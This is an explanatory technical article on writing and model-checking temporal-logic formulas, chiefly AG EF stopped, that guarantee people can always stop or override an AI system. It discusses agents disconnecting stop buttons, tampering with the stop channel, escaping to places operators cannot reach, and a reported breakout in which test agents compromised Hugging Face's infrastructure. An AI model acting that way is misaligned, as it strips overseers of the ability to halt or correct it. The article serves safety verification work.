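# Specifying and model checking that humans can always still shut down or override an AI system

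## Human intervention as a statement about possible futures

Model checking is an automatic way of finding out whether the design of a system has a property that its designers want. An engineer lists the states the system can be in and the moves between them, and writes the property as a formula of temporal logic, a logic with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". A program called a model checker then searches the model and either confirms the formula or shows where it fails. Designers of chips and communication protocols have relied on the method for decades. The property at issue here concerns AI systems: whatever the system does, people can still shut it down or override it. In computation tree logic (CTL), the simplest way to write this is

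AG EF stopped

which means that from every state the system can get into, some continuation leads to a state in which it has stopped.

### What the definitions of loss of control have in common

Policy documents usually express the same goal negatively, as avoiding loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's definition ended instead with "no clear path to regaining control". Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote that wording in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, alongside the European Union's description of the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The EU description comes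 from the July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

The key words in these definitions are "ability", "path", "regain" and "impossible", which describe what could happen rather than what has happened. A system could meet the European definition while doing exactly what its owners want, if they could no longer stop it, and another could misbehave without meeting the definition, as long as someone could reliably correct it or switch it off.

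Some definitions of loss of control describe actual events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compared definitions for the safety organisation Apollo Research, reproduce one from a US bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. Under that bill, a system that acts against its instructions or subverts a shutdown mechanism counts as a case of loss of control, even if an operator turns it off a minute later. An investigator could check for such behaviour in a good log, but could not tell from any log whether a stop was still possible at a moment when nobody tried one.

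The 2026 wording also groups cases where regaining control is impossible with cases where it is extremely costly, and a formula has to keep these apart. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its taxonomy of incidents on this difference. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan can work, so the effort has to go into prevention. If it is extremely costly, a response exists, but the most extreme response on Gruetzemacher's scale is to shut down power and production infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage. AG EF stopped rules out only the impossible case. It holds for a system with a working switch, and it also holds when the only remaining way to stop the system is to black out a region, because a path to a stop still exists.

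There is also a gap between what is possible and what people can bring about. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most of this literature discusses loss of control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires far more than a stop switch, since an operator who can only turn a system off cannot get anything useful out of it. "Reliably", which also appears in the European definition, is a stronger word than "possibly". People have certainly lost the ability to shut the system down if no path leads to a stop, but they may also have lost it if such a path exists but depends on luck. AG EF stopped is therefore a fairly weak minimum requirement.

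### States, paths and the tree of futures

A program can check a claim about what is possible only if "possible" has an exact meaning, which a transition system provides. A transition system is a set of states and the allowed moves between them, with each state labeled with the basic facts that are true in it, such as "stopped". By convention, a path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the allowed moves. Every state therefore needs at least one move out of it, so a state in which the system has come to rest gets a move back to itself.

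A domestic boiler will do as an illustration. It has four states and these moves:

- from idle, to heating or to off
- from heating, back to idle or, if a relay sticks, to jammed
- from off, to off again or to idle
- from jammed, only to jammed

The switch works when the boiler is idle. A jammed boiler burns on and ignores it.

We can draw a tree by starting from one state, adding every move out of it, then every move out of the states those moves reach, and so on. The tree never ends, even though the boiler has only four states. Each branch is a path, which is one way things could go.

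The tree holds information that a list of paths lacks. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, a set of university lecture slides, illustrates this with two drinks machines. After taking a coin, the first machine can still deliver either soda or beer. The second blocks one of its two buttons as it takes the coin, so it can then deliver only one of the drinks. The customer has no say in either case. Both machines produce the same repeating sequences of a payment followed by one drink or the other, so comparing only the sequences can't distinguish them. Logs can hide the loss of a shutdown option in the same way, since two AI systems may have identical logs even though the shutdown switch has stopped working in one of them.

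### The operators

CTL is a logic for statements about such trees. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson originally used it for model checking, as did Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in a slightly different form. Each operator is a pair of letters. The first letter is A, for all paths that start in the present state, or E, for at least one. The second specifies states on the path: X for the next state, F for some state now or later, and G for every state from now on. The until operator, U, connects two conditions.

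| Formula | It holds in a state when | Where it holds in the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| EX off | some single move leads to off | idle, off |
| EF off | some path reaches off, now or later | idle, heating, off |
| AF off | every path reaches off, now or later | off |
| AG not off | no path ever reaches off | jammed |
| E[heating U idle] | some path stays in heating until it reaches idle | heating, idle |

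Until (U) is the basic operator, and the operators with F and G are defined from it. A path satisfies p U q if q holds at some position j ≥ 0 on the path and p holds at every position before j. Because j may be 0, the present state counts, so AF off holds in off itself and idle appears in the last row. EF q is short for E[true U q], and AF q for A[true U q]. AG q is short for "not EF not q", which means that no path leads to a state where q fails.

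Substituting EF stopped for q turns the whole requirement into "not EF not EF stopped", which means that the system can never reach a state from which stopping is impossible. This version is often more useful for reviewing a design because it describes what to look for.

### Why the requirement is an invariant

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state a system can reach, such as "the pressure is below three bar". In CTL, AG p means that p is an invariant.

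In AG EF stopped, the condition p is EF stopped, which is itself a statement about the future. EF stopped is true in some states and false in others, so it defines the set of states where it is true. AG EF stopped is true if the system always stays in that set.

For the boiler, EF off holds in idle, heating and off. The move from heating to jammed leads out of this set, so AG EF off fails in heating. It also fails in idle, even for a new boiler that has never jammed, because the jammed state is reachable from there. If the boiler has a relay that cannot stick, that move is deleted from the model, and AG EF off holds in idle, heating and off. AF off still fails in idle, since the boiler may alternate between idle and heating forever while nobody touches the switch. Most owners want this behaviour from a boiler, and the choice between the two formulas depends on such preferences.

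Whether a state belongs to the EF set depends on the sequences of moves that can follow it, so someone who inspects only the present state may see nothing wrong. Safety engineers have a way to classify such states. Barrett and colleagues apply to AI a method from safety-critical industries called STAMP, which treats a system as a control structure that its controller must keep within safety constraints. The accompanying hazard analysis defines a hazard as a state that can lead to a loss, so a state with no path to a stop can be a hazard well before anything goes wrong.

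Leaving the set of states that have a path to a stop is also permanent. If a state with no path to a stop had a move to a state with such a path, that move followed by the path would be a path to a stop from the original state, a contradiction. Every move from a state with no path to a stop therefore leads to another such state. Together these states form a trap, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it has entered and that contains no intervention state, meaning no state in which a human intervention has taken effect.

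Within the model, "impossible to regain control" is a one-way step. If people facing a real system find a way back from a state that the model places in the trap, the model was missing a move. Gruetzemacher argues that security engineering can turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones, for example through a rapid shutdown mechanism for energy infrastructure, physically operated by humans. In a transition system, this physical safeguard adds a move from states that used to lie in the trap to a state in which the system has stopped.

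### The formula as a safety specification

A formula gives no assurance by itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a research programme that requires three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines mathematically the effects that people are willing to accept; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Here, AG EF stopped is a modest safety specification, since it covers a single property. The transition system serves as the world model and the model checker as the verifier. This proof, too, holds only relative to the world model, so if a household's boiler has a fifth state that the model omits, the proof gives that household no assurance.

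For the most capable AI systems, the programme is still mostly a plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly judges that formal methods are currently neither common nor practical for frontier systems and cannot support strong assurances about how those systems behave. It also names smaller targets for proof, including AI-written code, the software scaffolding around a model, and containment measures.

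Those smaller targets are the encouraging part for shutdown. The stop channel includes everything, human and technical, that carries a shutdown or override order and puts it into effect. Much of it is ordinary software, hardware and procedure, so it is far more like a containment measure than the inside of a neural network.

### What people want from a stop channel

The same Singapore document has a companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One of its ten principles is interruptibility, which means that human operators should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. The practical guidance is for developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system, and to provide grades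 of intervention, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. Halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so whoever controls the environment it runs in is also responsible for reverting those effects when necessary. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets related requirements for high-risk systems, including a "stop" button and the power to override or reverse an output.

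Much of the principle translates word for word. "At any point" becomes AG and "able to" becomes EF. Pausing gives AG EF paused, and redirecting gives AG EF manual, where "manual" labels the states in which a human directs the work. Reversal is harder to translate. The closest standard formula is AG EF start, a textbook example that Farzan includes, which means that the system can always return to its initial state. This is too strong for an agent that has sent an email or paid an invoice, because no later state is one in which the email was never sent. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide what counts as undoing an action, which might be a refund or a restored backup.

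The formula EF stopped does not express "safely". It is satisfied even if the stop comes after the damage or causes damage of its own, so deadlines and the damage done by stopping need separate treatment. The ban on tampering affects the model as well as the formula. If the agent can disable part of the stop channel, the model must include the moves by which it could do so. Otherwise, the formula may hold only because the engineer left them out. Huawei's security policy for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbids two such moves: disabling the "back" key and disabling the function that terminates a process.

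## Choosing the formula and the states that count as intervention

In model checking, "stopped" is a label that the engineer attaches to some of the states. If the engineer chooses those states carelessly, almost any system can satisfy AG EF stopped. It is best to choose the states before choosing the formula's operators.

### What counts as stopped

Suppose an AI agent is writing a financial report and has passed the search for company filings to another agent, which runs on a different firm's servers. An operator orders the report agent to stop. At least three labels could describe success:

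- stop-sent: the operator has given the order
- halted: the report agent's own process has ended
- safe-halted: that process has ended, so has every job it started or delegated, and whatever it was operating is in a condition in which people can safely leave it

Suppose the other firm's servers ignore the order and the search runs indefinitely. AG EF stop-sent holds, because the operator can always press the button. AG EF halted also holds, because pressing the button always ends the report agent's process. Only AG EF safe-halted exposes the fault. It fails because no path from the handover onwards leads to a state in which the search has ended.

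In general, if every state labeled q is also labeled p, then AG EF q implies AG EF p, because any path that reaches q also reaches p. The reverse does not follow. Widening a label therefore makes the formula easier to satisfy, and if the label covers every state, the formula holds in every model, because the present state counts as part of the path. That a system satisfies AG EF stopped means little unless we know which states its engineers labeled "stopped".

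### Definitions from law

The law gives engineers only limited help in deciding which states count as intervention. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and finds binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

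The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, defines a full shutdown fairly precisely. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models, before they began training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant that training had stopped, and that the model and all its derivatives had stopped operating wherever the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies, many fine-tuned versions, and copies combined with other software. In these respects the definition is stronger than "halted", which an engineer might apply to a single running process while overlooking a separate training job.

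The definition's weak point is that it covers only copies the developer controls. If a thief runs a stolen copy, the developer can achieve a full shutdown by switching off all the others while the stolen one keeps running. The bill dealt with the theft and escape of a model separately, as safety incidents. If the definition were used as a label in a temporal formula, each copy that escaped the developer's control would perversely reduce the number of copies to halt. The limit makes sense in a statute, because a law can hardly require a company to switch off machines it can't access. An engineer writing a specification has no such reason to adopt it. If the label covers every copy, AG EF fails as soon as the formal model contains a move that lets a copy escape to a place nobody can reach, and the engineer needs to see that failure.

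The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the state the system ends up in. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the stop button or a similar procedure must let a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act qualifies both this requirement and the power to override with "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities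 must comply by 2 August 2030.

Engineers have to decide what "safe state" means, which Perez counts among the hard questions that the Act does not answer. A chatbot is in a safe state when its process has ended, but an autopilot that switches off in mid-flight with no pilot at the controls is not. For an aircraft, the intervention state therefore has to be one in which a pilot has the controls. Because shutting down an autopilot safely requires this handoff, it makes sense that Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list "generalizable shutdown and handoff" as a single research direction.

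If it matters that people can both switch the system off and steer it, as it does in Article 14, the specification needs AG EF stopped and AG EF manual as separate formulas. The combined formula AG EF (stopped or manual) is weaker because it also holds for a system that people can steer but never switch off, or the reverse.

### Delegated jobs

When defining the label, engineers are most likely to miss work that an agent has delegated to others. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that very general capabilities will first appear in networks of specialised agents that delegate tasks to each other. They want authorised overseers to be able to stop an agent's individual actions as well as its whole execution. They also want overseers who stop an agent to have reliable tracking of every sub-process it may have started or delegated elsewhere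 in the agents' environment.

In a transition system, each state must therefore record which delegated jobs are still open, and only states with no open jobs may carry the label safe-halted. The records must also include every job an agent can start. Otherwise, a model built from them will show no open jobs while an unrecorded job is running, and the formula will pass because that state is wrongly labelled safe-halted.

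An incident from July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability broke out onto the internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A label defined over Hugging Face's machines would have been true as soon as the intrusion ended there, even if the agents were still running elsewhere.

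### Endings that are not interventions

The label should also exclude endings that no human brought about. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models an agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. It requires that every sub-task eventually ends as completed, in error or canceled. A system with no way to cancel sub-tasks could still meet this requirement if every sub-task finished or failed by itself. Only "canceled" could count as an intervention state, and even that label is too broad, because either the user or an external agent or tool can cancel a sub-task.

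AG EF canceled would not be the right formula for such a model either. Allegrini and colleagues specify that a sub-task in error stays in error, so no path leads from there to "canceled" and the formula fails. Yet nobody needs to cancel a job that is already dead. The requirement needs a condition:

AG(active → EF canceled)

Here "active" labels the states in which the sub-task can still act, and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". None of the fourteen sub-task properties in the paper has this form, although the model lets users cancel sub-tasks at various points.

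The paper does require a canceled sub-task to stay canceled, and AG EF halted lacks any such guarantee. It holds for an agent that a watchdog program restarts one second after every stop, because the path has by then passed through a halted state. Requiring the system to stay halted forever would go too far the other way. People often stop a system to inspect it and then want it back, and Tomašev and colleagues ask for safe resumption procedures for stops that prove unwarranted. A reasonable compromise is a target that the system can leave only when a human orders it to. With "restart" as the label for states in which a human has given that order, CTL can express this target as

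halted and not E[not restart U (not halted and not restart)]

which means that the system is halted and that no path gets it running again before someone has ordered a restart. If this expression replaces "stopped" in AG EF stopped, the agent with the watchdog fails.

### The candidate formulas

Once the label is settled, the engineer can choose among several formulas that all sound like "people can stop it".

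| Formula | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| EF stopped | From the start state, some path leads to a stop | A trap that the system can enter a minute after launch |
| AG EF stopped | From every reachable state, some path leads to a stop | A stop that depends on luck, or comes very late |
| AG EX stop-sent | In every reachable state, the order can be given at the next move | An order that has no effect |
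| AG AF stopped | Every path from every reachable state comes to a stop | Stops that follow a fixed timetable, whatever people order |
| AG(stop-sent → AF stopped) | Every order leads to a stop | A system in which nobody can give the order |

EF stopped is useful mainly as a sanity check. If it fails, either the system has no working stop or the engineer has made a mistake in the model.

AG AF stopped is too strong for most purposes, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can control the system. It forbids any path on which the system keeps working indefinitely, so it would rule out a hospital monitor that runs for as long as the hospital needs it. If a stop is permanent in the model, every run must end. If the system can restart, a reboot every Sunday night satisfies the formula, even if the staff cannot stop the monitor between reboots.

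AG EX stop-sent concerns only the button and has two technical quirks. The "next move" has no fixed length, since a move may stand for a millisecond in one model and a working day in another. The formula also applies to states in which the system has already stopped, where it requires that someone can give the order again. Writing AG(running → EX stop-sent), where "running" holds in every state that is not stopped, removes that requirement.

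Most engineers would first write AG(stop-sent → AF stopped), which concerns what happens after someone has pressed the button. This formula has a serious loophole. "If the order is sent, then ..." is true wherever nobody sends the order, so an agent that disconnects the button before anyone can use it satisfies the formula.

The two formulas about the button each make up for a weakness in the other, and together they imply AG EF stopped. If the system is already stopped in a reachable state, EF stopped holds there because the present state counts. If it is running, AG(running → EX stop-sent) guarantees a next state in which someone has sent the order, and every path from that state reaches a stop. Since every state has at least one path, a path to a stop exists. The two formulas also guarantee that once the order is sent, the system stops whichever path it takes.

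This pair is close to what people mean by a working stop button, but it fails if there is a single state, perhaps during start-up or a brief network outage, in which the operator cannot send the order at the next move. AG EF stopped is still useful because it can hold despite such an outage, as long as the outage can end. A sensible specification uses AG EF safe-halted as the minimum for the whole system and applies the stricter pair to the parts of its operation in which people must be able to stop it on demand.

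Even together, the two formulas describe only the ability to intervene. Perez recounts how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Any rider could have pressed the button at once, so a model of that escalator could satisfy both formulas. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has objected to possibility properties on related grounds, because they guarantee nothing about what will happen.

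### Why a linear-time formula cannot express it

Many verification tools use linear-time temporal logic, in which a formula describes a single path and a model satisfies the formula if every path from its start state does. For example, G F stopped means that the path reaches a stopped state infinitely often. A short proof shows that no linear-time formula is equivalent to AG EF p.

The larger of two models has two states, s and t, and p holds only in t. From s the system can stay in s or move to t, and from t it can only stay in t. The smaller model has only the state s, and the system can only stay there. Both models start in s.

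AG EF p is true in the larger model, because s has a move to t, where p already holds. It is false in the smaller model, which has no state where p holds.

Suppose that some linear-time formula f meant the same as AG EF p. Then f would be true of the larger model, so every path of that model would satisfy f. One of those paths, which stays in s forever, is also the only path of the smaller model, so f would be true of the smaller model as well. But AG EF p is false there, so no such formula exists.

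The argument does not depend on the operators of the linear-time logic, so adding more operators would not help. It rules out every requirement that can be checked one path at a time. It also shows why logs may not reveal the loss of a stop button, since the smaller model represents an agent working with its button disconnected.

Deleting moves from a model cannot make a true linear-time formula false, provided that every state keeps at least one move, because the remaining paths were all there before. But it can make AG EF stopped false, as deleting the move from s to t does in the proof. A team that tightens an agent's permissions can therefore keep its linear-time results, but it has to check the shutdown requirement again because it may have removed the only way to a stop.

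The nearest linear-time substitutes are G F stopped and G(stop-sent → F stopped). They are equivalent to AG AF stopped and AG(stop-sent → AF stopped), so they have the same faults. The first forbids uninterrupted work, and a system with a disconnected button satisfies the second.

### A slip in print

It is easy to choose the wrong operators, and the paper by Allegrini and colleagues still contains one such mistake after a revision. Their requirements for the main agent, which they call the host agent, include two for reachability. The first is that a reply from the host agent should be "always possible to reach", but the formula given for it is EF(Resp_H), where Resp_H stands for the reply. The second has the same wording and the same form of formula, for a state in which the language model builds a plan of sub-tasks.

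EF only tests what is reachable from the start state, so neither formula expresses the "always". Suppose the host agent answers one request and then locks up, waiting for a tool that never responds. EF(Resp_H) is true at the start, because the first reply is reachable. But the property as stated in words is false, and so is AG EF(Resp_H), the formula that matches it. The paper clearly intends the stronger property, since it explains reachability as getting to the goal "without deadlocks or inescapable loops". The revised version changes several other formulas, replacing EX with AF in one, but leaves these two unchanged.

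The slip does limited damage in its original setting, because another property on the list, AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H), requires a reply to every request and would be violated if a user made a second request after the system locked up. Someone who reused the pattern for an emergency stop might have no other property to catch the problem, since EF stopped is true even of a system that people can stop only on its first day.

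Checking a formula on a tiny model where it should fail is an easy way to catch such errors. For example, in the idle state of the boiler with the sticking relay, EF off holds but AG EF off does not. Someone who meant to write AG EF off but wrote EF off would notice the mistake when the check passed.

### The same property under other names

Control engineers call the property nonblocking. In supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham founded in the 1980s, the designer of a factory line or a transport system marks certain states as acceptable end states, such as those in which a job is complete. The system is nonblocking if it can reach a marked state from every state it can get into. If the marked states are the stopped ones, nonblocking is the same as AG EF stopped. The theory also includes algorithms for constructing a controller that keeps a system nonblocking.

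The usual definition of nonblocking is consistent with the proof above, even though it uses sequences of events. For a system in which the events so far determine the present state, the definition requires that every sequence the system can produce is the beginning of some sequence it can produce that ends in a marked state. Whether a sequence meets this requirement therefore depends on which other sequences the system can produce. No linear-time formula can express this, because whether a path satisfies such a formula depends on that path alone.

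Hardware designers call AG EF reset the reset property. It means that whatever the circuit has done, it can get back to its reset state. The reset state is a known condition from which normal operation can begin again, so it is a better model for safe-halted than mere inactivity.

For computer programs, the corresponding formula is AG EF terminating, which means that a program can still finish from every state it can reach. When a program has finitely many states and chooses its moves at random with fixed probabilities, this is equivalent to terminating with probability 1. Let n be the number of states and r the smallest probability of any move. If the formula holds, every reachable state has a path to termination of at most n − 1 moves, which the program follows with probability at least r^(n−1). The chance that it is still running after k rounds of n − 1 moves is therefore at most (1 −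 r^(n−1))^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Conversely, if the program can reach a state with no path to termination, it has a positive probability of doing so and then running forever.

This equivalence lets us infer "will stop" from "can stop" only when the probabilities are fixed, so it does not apply to AI systems in general. Operators do not press buttons at random, and an agent that avoids the one move leading to a stop may never stop.

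## Building the model to be checked

To check AG EF stopped, an engineer must build a transition system for the model checker. The main decisions are which facts about the system to track, who makes each move, and whether the modeled agent may do anything its tools allow or only what one particular agent would do.

The example here is an AI agent that maintains a company's file servers. It tidies directories, moves files, and occasionally runs an irreversible bulk deletion. An operator can order it to stop.

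### Facts that become state variables

A complete description of this system would include every message the agent has read and every file on the servers. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) reduce such a description to a short list of true-or-false facts that an engineer chooses for the application. Their examples include whether the agent can write files, is inside a protected directory or has made an irreversible call. Each state is one combination of true and false values, so k facts give at most 2^k states.

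The list is long enough if the present state and the next action predict what happens next as well as the full history would. Baheri and Wei tested this on logs from a file-system sandbox, where an agent needed confirmation before changing production files. For each pair of state and action with enough data, they checked whether the next state also depended on the state before the current one. They found no such dependence in any of 15 pairs, but after they deleted the fact that recorded the confirmation, they found it in four of seven. They point out that the test can show that a list is inadequate but can never show that it is adequate, partly because the test covers only situations that appear in the logs.

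That limit is a particular problem for the condition of the stop channel, since a broken stop button may not show up in logs. The engineer has to add such facts to the model deliberately. The file-server model tracks whether the operator can reach the job and how far a stop order has got, as well as what the agent is doing and whether people have lost files. Many combinations of these facts cannot occur, so the model needs only seven states.

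| State | What is happening | Next state, and who makes the move |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent has no task | Working (agent) |
| Working | The agent is doing routine maintenance | Idle, Batch or Detached (agent); StopSent (operator) |
| Batch | An irreversible bulk deletion is running | Loss (agent) |
| Loss | The deletion has destroyed files that people needed | Working or Batch (agent) |
| StopSent | The operator has ordered a stop, which has not yet taken effect | Stopped (machinery) |
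| Stopped | The agent has halted | Idle (operator) |
| Detached | The job is running where the operator cannot reach it | Detached (agent) |

The system starts in Idle. Loss is the harm state, in which the damage that the intervention was meant to prevent has happened. The label "stopped" holds only in Stopped.

A colleague could dispute several of these choices. The operator has no move in Batch because the deletion tool ignores orders until it has finished, and someone should verify that it does. The model also doesn't record past deletions, so when the agent goes from Loss back to Working, it is in the same state as before the deletion, although the files are still gone. This doesn't affect whether AG EF stopped holds, but a formula for checking in Working whether people have already lost files would need one more fact.

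### Who makes each move

A system is closed if its own state determines how it behaves, and open if its behaviour also depends on its environment. Ordinary CTL treats every system as closed. Godefroid's *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* uses a vending machine to show why this is a problem. The machine boils water, lets the customer choose coffee or tea, and serves the drink. The formula AG EF tea is true of its transition system, because every state has a path to one where tea is served. But if the customer always chooses coffee, the machine will never serve tea.

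Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking Revisited* develops module checking, a stricter test for open systems. It tests a formula against every possible environment, and an environment may refuse any of its own moves as long as it leaves the system some way to continue. Bozzelli and Murano's *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL* Module Checking* (2017) notes that a system that passes this test also passes the ordinary one, but the reverse is not always true. For a fixed formula, such as AG EF stopped, module checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model.

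A shutdown model must keep every move available to the real operator as an open choice, because the requirement concerns what the operator could do. If the operator were given the customer's role, the requirement would fail for every system that only an operator can stop, because the operator might never press the button.

Scripting the operator's behaviour can cause both false passes and false failures. If the script has the operator stop the agent as soon as it starts working, the agent never reaches Batch or Detached, and AG EF stopped passes without those states being checked. If the script instead has the operator wait for an alarm that never sounds, the move from Working to StopSent disappears and the formula fails, even though the system has a working stop button. Where staff are sometimes absent, for example at night, it is better to add a state variable that records whether someone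 is on duty and to give the operator moves only in states where someone is.

The model checker treats all moves alike when it evaluates AG EF stopped, but the engineer needs to know who owns each move to interpret the paths it finds. In Working, the operator can send a stop order at once, and the machinery makes the remaining moves. From Loss, the operator has to wait for the agent to return to Working, so that path depends on the agent's cooperation.

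### A free agent or a fixed policy

The model can leave the agent free by including every move that its tools and permissions allow, however unlikely it seems, or fix the agent's behavior by including only the moves it would make under one policy (a rule for choosing actions).

Fixing the agent's policy makes the model smaller, but the results then apply only to that policy. In the same sandbox, Baheri and Wei computed a safety certificate that covered only the agent that produced the logs. Under that certificate, the computed risk of harm was zero and no actions were forbidden, yet an adversarial agent working under it caused harm with probability 1. Companies often replace the language model behind an agent within months, so such a certificate soon goes out of date. The certificate they propose instead covers any agent that uses the same tools behind the same filter.

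However, if AG EF stopped holds for the free agent, it may still fail for some agents that the model covers, because removing moves can make the formula false. For example, an agent that responds to every loss by starting another deletion has no move from Loss to Working, so once it enters Batch or Loss, it can never reach a stop. In the free model, both states have a path to a stop. A result such as "no agent can reach Loss", by contrast, would carry over to every agent that the model covers.

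Letting the agent in the model take any available action still makes sense, since nobody can be sure what the next version will do. But the engineer should then check each path to a stop for moves made by the agent.

### Which way the model can safely be wrong

No model matches the real system exactly, so engineers usually try to build an over-approximation, which allows every move the real system can make and possibly more. This is safe for claims that something never happens, because if no path in the larger model leads to Loss, no path in the real system does either.

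An over-approximation typically arises when an engineer shrinks a large system by merging its states into groups, as *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) describes. The smaller model has a move from one group to another whenever any state in the first has a move to a state in the second. In general, a CTL formula that is true in the smaller model is guaranteed to be true in the real system only if it makes claims about all paths and none about the existence of a path. The paper's counterexample is a counter that goes up or down by one at each step. In a coarse model, some path brings it to zero in exactly three moves, but in a finer model of the same counter no such path exists.

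Merging states can give a model moves that the real system cannot make. If a model of a counter merges all positive numbers into one state, that state can move to zero because 1 can, so the model allows a counter at 50 to reach zero in a single move. Something similar happens in the file-server model if the engineer merges Working and Batch into a state called Busy, perhaps because the logs record only that the agent was busy. Busy can move to StopSent because Working can, so the operator seems able to interrupt a deletion.

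Leaving moves out of the model causes the opposite problem, because it can hide traps. *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) describes a controller for an aircraft's landing gear. If the power fails in flight while the gear is up, the controller restarts in its initial state with the lever set to "retract". It then reaches a state in which it cannot extend the gear until it is switched off and on again. Onderka and Ratschan based the example on a bug they found in a real program. The requirement that the gear can always be extended again has the form AG EF, and a model of normal flight alone would satisfy it because it leaves out the power failure.

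Checking AG EF stopped therefore requires bounding the system's behavior from both sides. For the AG part, the model must include every state the system might reach, so it can contain extra moves but must not miss real ones. The EF part may use only moves that really exist, so leaving some out is safe but adding any is dangerous. Advice written for one kind of claim can be harmful for the other. For example, Baheri and Wei ask the engineer to list the possible outcomes of every tool call and say that adding outcomes is always safe, which is true for their purpose of bounding the risk of harm. But if an engineer checking the EF part added "the agent stops" as a precaution, the model could show a way to stop the system from a state where none exists.

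Many verification tools start from a coarse over-approximation of the system and add detail only where it produces a false alarm. Onderka and Ratschan point out that this method cannot soundly check AG EF requirements.

### Must-moves and may-moves

The usual solution is a model with two sets of moves. A must-move is one that the real system certainly has, and a may-move is one that it might have. Every must-move is also a may-move. *Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) defines both exactly for models that merge states into groups. Group A has a may-move to group B if at least one state in A has a move into B, and a must-move if every state in A has one. So if A has a must-move to B and B has one to C, the system can get from any state in A to some state in C.

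The may-moves together form an over-approximation, while the must-moves leave out everything doubtful. A formula can now be true, false or unknown.

| Formula | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| EF stopped | Some path of must-moves reaches a stop | No path of may-moves reaches a stop |
| AG p | p is true in every state that may-moves can reach | Must-moves can reach a state where p is false |
| AG EF stopped | From every state that may-moves can reach, must-moves lead to a stop | Must-moves can reach a state from which no may-moves lead to a stop |

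In all other cases the value is unknown. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues rely on a theorem that if the check returns true or false, that answer also holds for the real system. The third value adds little computation, since according to Godefroid a three-valued check reduces to two ordinary ones.

In the merged file-server model, the move from Busy to StopSent is only a may-move, because Batch lacks it. Busy has no must-moves, since Working and Batch have no destination in common. EF stopped is therefore unknown in Busy, even though it is true in both Working and Batch. The engineer can resolve this by splitting Busy back into those two states.

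Onderka and Ratschan's open-source tool, machine-check, does this kind of refinement automatically. It begins with many of the system's inputs marked as unknown. Whenever the answer comes out unknown, it fills in some of the missing detail that caused this and tries again. They prove that for a finite system, this process ends with the correct answer.

### An escape route that does not exist

Engineers don't have to write the whole model by hand, but models from other sources need the same care. For example, a language model can translate a description of the system into a formal planning language. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations had the right meaning on one benchmark. They add that translations into formal languages are usually valid code, so a tool may accept a wrong model without reporting an error.

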